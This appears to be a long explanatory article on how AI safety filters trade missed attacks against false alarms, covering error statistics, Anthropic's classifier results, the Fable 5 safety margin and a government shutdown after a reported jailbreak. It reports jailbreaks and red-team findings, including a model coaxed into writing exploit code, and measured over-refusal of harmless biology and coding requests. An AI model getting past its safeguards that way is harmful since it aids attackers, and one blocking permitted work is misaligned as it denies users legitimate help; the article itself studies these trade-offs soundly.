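# How AI safety teams explain unavoidable error to leaders who demand zero

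## Why safety filters make mistakes and how the mistakes are counted

Companies that run chatbots, email services and social networks use automated filters to keep harmful material away from their users and to stop some users from getting harmful help. Every such filter lets some harmful material through and blocks some harmless material. The people who build filters spend much of their time deciding how many of each kind of mistake to accept. When officials, executives, customers and the public learn that a filter has failed, they often ask why anyone should accept any mistakes.

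The builders usually start their reply by saying that the technology will always make some errors. "Every ML/AI system, regardless of the use case, will make errors," Rebecca Portnoff wrote in *Performance*, an article on testing machine learning (ML) systems. Portnoff heads data science at Thorn, which builds software to detect the sexual abuse of children. A miss can leave a child unidentified and suffering abuse for months or years longer. A false alarm takes moderators and analysts away from urgent cases.

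### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels a request, a reply or a post as harmful or harmless, so the service can block it, reroute it or send it to a human reviewer. Typically the classifier first produces a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the material is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on everything that scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a machine learning lesson, gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. With the same emails and the same model, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

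Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Actually harmful | Actually harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | True positive (a catch) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| Classifier lets it pass | False negative (a miss) | True negative (correctly let through) |

Engineers summarise the table with three ratios, which Google defines as follows:

- Recall = catches ÷ (catches + misses). This is the share of all harmful material that the classifier catches.
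- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + harmless items let through). This is the share of all harmless material that the classifier wrongly flags.
- Precision = catches ÷ (catches + false alarms). This is the share of flagged material that really is harmful.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all material that is harmful before any filtering. When the base rate is low, even a filter with high recall and a low false positive rate can have surprisingly low precision. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy), and its filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter catches 99 of the harmful requests and misses 1, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 flagged requests are harmful, so precision is about 9%,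 and a reviewer will find that about ten in every eleven flags are wrong.

Now the operator raises the threshold, which lowers recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The table compares this threshold with the original one and the two extremes.

| Setting | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
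| Higher threshold | 90 | 10 | about 100 | about 47% |
| Block everything | 100 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Filter switched off | 0 | 100 | 0 | no flags |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 9 more harmful requests and blocks about 900 more harmless ones, or about 100 extra false alarms for each extra catch. No statistic can settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because it depends on what the filter guards against. It is worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone build a weapon, but probably unreasonable if the filter is looking for rude jokes.

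Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* arrives at the same 9% with a medical test that errs 1% of the time and a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Among 1,000 people there will be about 11 positive results, 10 of them false. In both examples the false positive rate is ten times the base rate, and that ratio almost entirely determines the precision. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, precision is rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)). If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same filter at its lower threshold would have a precision of about 91%. An executive who expects one product to match another's precision is therefore comparing their users as much as their filters.

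Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly worthless here, though Portnoff remarks that it is the measure most people think of first. At the lower threshold, the example filter makes 1,001 wrong decisions in a million, for an accuracy of 99.9%. With the filter off, 100 decisions would be wrong, for an accuracy of 99.99%. Even at the higher threshold, with about 110 errors, the filter is slightly less accurate than no filter. Google gives a simpler example in which 1% of items are positive, so a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate "despite being useless".

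### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

The third row of the table matters for any argument about zero. A filter that blocks everything misses nothing, so a demand for zero misses alone is easy to meet. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which describes a change in how the company trains its models to handle risky questions, acknowledges in passing that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". Leaders presumably want zero misses from a service that still works, so their demand involves both the number of misses and the number of harmless requests blocked.

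Lowering one of the two error rates raises the other, and the increase gets larger as the first rate nears zero. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, illustrated this with made-up figures in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018). Cutting one rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting the first again, to 0.1%, might raise the other to 2%. Gmail's designers stopped well short of those last reductions and gave priority to protecting legitimate email. By Bursztein's account, the spam filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of legitimate email and let through 0.1% of spam, because the designers reasoned that users would rather delete the occasional piece of junk than lose an important message.

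Recent tests of AI filters show the same trade-off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the threshold of a filter called Jev and recorded how many harmful prompts the system answered and how many legitimate ones it refused. As one number fell, the other rose, but how sharply depended on the test set. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts, Jev's scores were so high that the system answered almost none of the prompts across a wide range of thresholds. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a harder set, the scores were lower and the choice of threshold mattered much more. A team that tested only on AdvBench could have told its leaders in good faith that the trade-off hardly existed.

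The threshold is easy to change, so leaders can set it themselves. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.4 for its detector of requests that combine text and images, favoring fewer false refusals. The paper does not present 0.4 as right for everyone, and another operator could change it without retraining anything.

Changing a filter's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better system can reduce both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 language models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. Across models, the two rates were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03, where −1 would mean that lower rates of one error always came with higher rates of the other). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Safety teams can accurately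 say that fewer misses will mean more false alarms from an existing filter, but that answer evades the question when a minister asks why the company has not built a better one.

### Why both errors rarely reach zero together

Even better filters make mistakes, partly because harmful and harmless requests can have identical wording. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. Suppose ten people send the same question and one of them means harm. A classifier that sees only the text gives all ten requests the same score, so it either blocks them all, with nine false alarms, or allows them all, with one miss. More training on the text can't change that. Knowing who the user is or what else they have asked can separate some of these cases. For such questions, OpenAI stopped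 making the model choose between full compliance and refusal, and instead trained it to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. This makes misjudging a user's intent less serious, but it doesn't make the intent easier to identify.

People also disagree about what is harmful, and developers train and test classifiers on their labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a test in which several people rated the same 225 prompts on a four-point scale of harm. When the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful, agreement was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, though most disagreements were by a single step on the four-point scale. The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts from cases that a strong classifier had got wrong, so the figure overstates disagreement about ordinary traffic, but borderline prompts are where the last few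 errors occur.

More training does not necessarily help with such cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three ways of teaching a model the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, including one that kept every annotator's view separate. None recovered accuracy on the posts where annotators had split. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, both people had highlighted largely the same words as evidence, so they had read the post the same way but drawn the line in different places. The paper concludes that on these posts the label "was never reliable".

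*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between annotators. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by marking a chatbot's harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was vile, when they were asked to judge only the reply. Sometimes the policy is vague, for instance about whether a chatbot that changes the subject has done enough. And some annotators hold different values. Only the misunderstandings are mistakes in the ordinary sense, and clearer instructions can fix them. The researchers also had five AI models label replies about drugs and weapons from a widely used safety dataset, and found that any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. They estimate that relabelling the whole dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. A reported recall of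 99% therefore means that the filter caught 99% of what one group of labellers, under one set of instructions, called harmful. A filter that made no errors on that group's labels would still make some on another group's.

Attackers adapt as well. Portnoff describes offenders as early adopters of new technology who change their behaviour to avoid detection, so a classifier that performed well in testing gets worse even though the classifier itself hasn't changed. Filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter does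 not. To avoid a trivial result, the paper considers only filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything.

The theorem is easy to oversell in a meeting. It rules out a general guarantee for external filters that use less compute than the model they guard, but it doesn't estimate the error rate of any filter now in use. It also rests on cryptographic assumptions, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The main result doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model it guards, though such a filter would need about as much compute to run, and someone would have to vouch for it too.

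### Random error and error under attack

A recall of 99% describes a filter well when its errors are random, as they are when people do not tailor harmful requests to evade it. People who ask for dangerous things carelessly or in distress do not study the classifier first, so it misses about 1 in 100 of their requests, roughly the same rate as in testing.

People who deliberately try to get past a filter cause a different kind of error. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) defines adversarial inputs as material that attackers craft to be "reliably misclassified". An attack that works reliably can be repeated, so the filter's past miss rate no longer predicts how many harmful requests will get through. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter missed one of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the sender of that request worked out why it passed and posted the method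 online, and all 100 senders used it the next month. The filter would then miss all 100. Its score for every other text would be unchanged, and a re-run of last month's test would still show 99%.

Even without sharing, attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If those tries were independent, a 7% success rate per try would produce that result, and the same safeguards could accurately be described as blocking 93% of attempts.

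An engineer and a security official can hear "99% blocked", take it in opposite ways, and both be right. To the engineer, it means that the number of harmful answers has fallen by a factor of 100. The official is thinking of one capable opponent, so hears that a way through exists and wants to know how long it takes to find and how many people can then use it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which it then wrongly follows), takes the official's view in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He writes that vendors advertise products that stop 95% of such attacks, but that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade".

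Neither reading is right for every filter. For self-harm, harassment or careless misuse, where few people are probing the system, the engineer's rate predicts what will happen. For weapons or data theft, it mostly measures how much effort the least determined attackers will put in. The rate still means something there, because many real attackers are not very determined. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an opinion piece from the AI security community AI Village, gives the example of malware, where simple manual tricks remain far more common than the sophisticated attacks in academic papers.

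### Why a test with no failures does not show a zero rate

A leader who has given up on "99%" may ask for a test that the filter passes completely. Surgeons had to interpret similarly perfect results decades ago, when reports on keyhole surgery described series of operations with no deaths, and in some cases no complications at all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* (1983): if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

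If each test fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher failure rate, n tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

For n = 3,000 the limit is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot's engineers send 3,000 harmless requests through the filter and it flags none, the false positive rate could still be 0.1%, which gave about 1,000 false alarms in the million-request example. To lower the limit to one in a million, they would need to send three million harmless requests without a single flag.

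The limit is an upper bound, and treating it as the best estimate causes problems. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations. They recommend that analysts state openly what they already know and combine it with the test results, since "it is better to be candid than conservative". The choice of starting assumption matters. After 3,000 clean tests, one textbook method of assuming no prior knowledge gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, and another gives about 1 in 6,000. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance prescribes the 3/n rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and that the rule can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

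The larger difficulty for AI filters is meeting the 3/n rule's conditions. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, violates independence and constant probability almost by design. Testers build on what they learned from the last attempt, so the attempts are not independent, and 3,000 variations on a dozen ideas may carry little more information than the dozen. The probability of success also changes. It rises when a more skilled attacker arrives, and it is nearly 1 for a method that works. Having no successes in 3,000 attempts therefore supports a limit of 0.1% only for similar attempts by similar people. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a study claims that no harm appeared, reviewers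 of medical evidence ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of cases observed.

### Residual risk

Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. It depends on how often harm still gets through and how bad that harm is, so a single miss in a million requests can be trivial or intolerable. Residual risk is assessed for the whole system because one safeguard may catch what another misses. If a filter misses 10 harmful requests, for example, the model behind it may refuse most of those.

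Two filters together can do better than one filter at any threshold. Suppose a system runs two filters in sequence, each at the higher setting from the example, with 90% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. If their errors are unrelated, the second catches 9 of the 10 harmful requests that the first misses. One gets through, as with the single filter at its lower threshold, but there are about 200 false alarms instead of 1,000. Engineers compare this arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers stack training, filters and monitoring. The benefit depends on the filters missing different requests. Two filters that learned from the same labels may miss the same 10, and an attacker looks for a request that passes both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that more systems now have several effective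 layers, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

A safety team can state part of its residual risk as a count by multiplying a measured rate by the traffic it expects. It can't do this for methods nobody has discovered yet, because they have no measured rate. AI Village's proposal for contracts between vendors and customers addresses this risk indirectly, by having the vendor state how well the model performs, how anyone can check, and how quickly the vendor will repair the model if performance falls below the promised level. The vendor would also need to break the figures down by type of harm, because a malware detector that catches 99.995% of all malware may catch only 99% of ransomware, which could be what the customer bought it to stop. Under attack, repair time matters at least as much as the catch rate, because a method does less damage if it works for two days than if it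 works for two months.

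## Anthropic's published figures for missed attacks and false alarms

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published figures on its filters' errors since early 2025. The filters have improved, but the apparently steady progress on false alarms is hard to measure because each new figure counts something slightly different from the last. In August 2026 the company announced a large cut in false alarms without giving a figure for missed attacks alongside it.

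### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters for a Claude model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The first constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

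The researchers mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers, so one leaked answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, matching the best tester's six answers out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who could look up the missing steps elsewhere would do better.

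Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made it answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract reflects the low end of that range. No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, a filter that blocked everything would also have stopped every attack, and the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

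The team then built an improved version with more examples of permitted content, new thresholds and a narrower list that covered only chemical weapons. To set the thresholds, they first capped false alarms on three sets of test prompts. On one set of real conversations, the filters could raise the false alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's. They then chose the setting that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps and accepted the remaining miss rate.

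Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the paper, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 conversations, and the company acknowledged that it was not statistically significant. When the team applied the improved methods to the original, broader list, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

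The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore apply to different systems. The paper's abstract distinguishes an "early" classifier from "enhanced" ones, but an executive skimming it could easily conclude that one system had achieved both.

Anthropic soon tested the newer technique against human attackers in a public demonstration. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to extract answers to eight chemical weapons questions from a guarded model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

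Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have repaired a weakness once it noticed one. Both points are fair, but the 4.4% was the share of a fixed set of attacks that got through, and in the demonstration a motivated crowd needed less than a week to find one attack that worked on everything.

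### The two-stage design of January 2026

The original filters judged requests and replies separately. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this, because some replies look harmless without the request that produced them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the reply and the request together. Testers found serious attacks against it less often, but it cost 50% more to run.

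To reduce computation, the researchers split the filtering into two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no work. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more computation. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses only if the combined score is too high. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the engineers can set the first threshold low. The system still misses any attack that stays below that threshold, because the exchange never reaches the second stage.

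The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores matched the external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. The probe and the classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's counts by assuming that the findings are independent.

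| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
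| Final version with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final version's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is based on a single finding. Its interval runs from about one in 8 million attempts to one in 36,000, and the upper end is above the oldest system's measured rate. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of their 14 combined findings. These intervals are too narrow because red-teaming attempts are not independent.

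A different group of testers might also do better. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe. The 569,000 attempts inside the programme had produced none.

Serious attacks on the final version took these testers a lot of work to find. They spent about 1,736 hours and found one. With so little data, the long-run average could be as low as 300 hours per finding or higher than 60,000. The bounty results alone don't establish that the final version is harder to break than earlier systems, although the tests on stored exchanges suggest it is. The rate of 0.005 per thousand counts discoveries of reusable attacks, so it is not the share of harmful requests that get through.

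In its public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that the final system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and that such refusals have fallen by 87% since the first version. According to the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month-long trial on live traffic, so it includes any harmful queries the system correctly flagged. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate still can't be much above 0.05%.

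The 87% drop in refusals is more misleading. It compares the final system's refusal rate, 0.05% of queries, with the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in 2025. Anthropic measured that increase on conversations, using a filter for chemical weapons only. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters.

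### Fable 5's safety margin and fallback

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously offered to the public, particularly at biology research and at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

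Anthropic later explained the tuning in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5 it made this margin "much larger than in any prior launch". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may only unlock requests inside it, which are unlikely to do harm.

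Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive by adding a fallback. When a classifier flags a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Someone with an innocent question will usually still get a useful answer. An attacker gets at most what the weaker model would provide, and that model has its own safeguards.

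A larger safety margin makes it harder to define a false positive. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", meaning everyday defensive work that could also help an attacker. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use as part of the safety margin, and it intends to allow benign work such as debugging. If a hospital hires someone to test its network by trying to break in, and Fable 5 passes the tester's questions to Opus, the tester has done nothing harmful and would call this a false alarm, but the classifier has worked correctly by Anthropic's definition.

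The launch post gives test results for missed attacks but no miss rate. An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. One external partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The post doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't use the 3/n rule to calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) sums up the evidence by calling the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

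Commentators disagreed about whether the safeguards were worth the false alarms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that they were, because the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

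An average of 5% can hide large differences between users. An unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The model's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
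| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the testers picked subjects close to the classifiers' targets. The breakdown by subject is more useful. In June, a biology teacher could expect to find Fable 5 nearly unusable for lesson planning, while a philosopher might never have noticed the filters. Coding could also be affected, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

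### Why 5% of sessions is not 100 times 0.05% of traffic

Anthropic's January and June figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Fable 5's filters fire 100 times as often as the earlier ones. The main reason is that the January figure counts queries, while the June figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests, independently of one another, it will fire at least once in about 0.5% of ten-request sessions and 4.9% of hundred-request sessions. The January filter could therefore have produced a figure of nearly 5% too, if Anthropic had counted long sessions instead of queries.

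Flags are not independent, since a student who asks one biology question will probably ask several. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, explains that the classifiers check every request, along with the files and search results that the model reads. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. A session counts once whether Opus answered 40 questions because the first one triggered the classifiers or answered only the last question. Nobody can convert the session figure into a rate per request without knowing how long the sessions were and how the flags clustered.

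The January system screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers also covered hacking, most other biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's outputs. Both figures include correct catches, and the session figure includes legitimate work that Anthropic meant to divert. The session figure went out of date within weeks. After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model, the company added another classifier, which flags harmless coding requests more often.

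### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. After the change, users could ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework with far fewer interruptions, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

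Anthropic's post gives no miss rate for either the old classifier or the new one. It says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. If the old classifier caught 99% of harmful biology requests and the new one catches 98%, misses would have doubled and "generally" would still be accurate. It would also be accurate if the new classifier caught more than the old one. Anthropic says both that it moved the boundary to let more requests through and that the classifier became better at telling requests apart. Moving the boundary this way normally adds misses, and the 85% could come from any mixture of the two changes.

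The meaning of the 85% also changed between August and September. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of its next model, applied it to a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same announcement says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. That part did not require a more accurate classifier, because the old policy had blocked those requests on purpose. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

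To judge the biology update, a decision-maker would first need to know what share of harmful requests each version catches on the same test set and how many requests the set contains, and then see the same comparison under sustained attack. They would also need to know how common biology fallbacks were before the 85% reduction. If fallbacks had affected 2% of sessions, for example, they would now affect 0.3%, but Anthropic hasn't published the original rate. It also hasn't said how many of the remaining fallbacks involve harmless requests, which a hospital or a university would want to know before buying.

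Anthropic evidently has some of these numbers. Its help page says it charges for certain requests blocked before the model replies, including those the biology classifier stops, and that these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November, says the safeguards still send many biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models, without saying how many.

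## The White House demand that Claude Fable 5 be impossible to jailbreak

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release, because officials had learned of a jailbreak that got past its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them the flaw was limited, and the company said publicly that probably no developer could yet prevent all jailbreaks. Neither argument persuaded them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique and promised the government closer cooperation on future models.

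### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model in the same way in April, saying it could do great damage in the wrong hands. The company justified offering a model of that class to everyone by pointing to Fable 5's stronger safeguards.

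A week before the launch, the White House issued an executive order on testing advanced models. The order was voluntary and avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

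Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report about a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

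Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a call about something else, and that Jassy was worried about every leading developer's models. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

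On Friday Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, who wanted the model taken down. He asked for more time and information and made no commitment. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

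The order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

### Conflicting accounts of 12 June

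The two sides disagree about much of what happened on the calls, and most of the people who described the calls to reporters did so anonymously.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei said the jailbreak was not serious and refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything, and the first call contained no details |
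| How long did it have? | Officials spent hours "begging" it to cooperate | Officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down |
| Was Amodei available? | Officials heard that he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| Had the government cleared the launch? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had approved the launch |

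David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest on-the-record account from the administration's side. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks also said that the administration issued the order reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. His account was partly second-hand, since he introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

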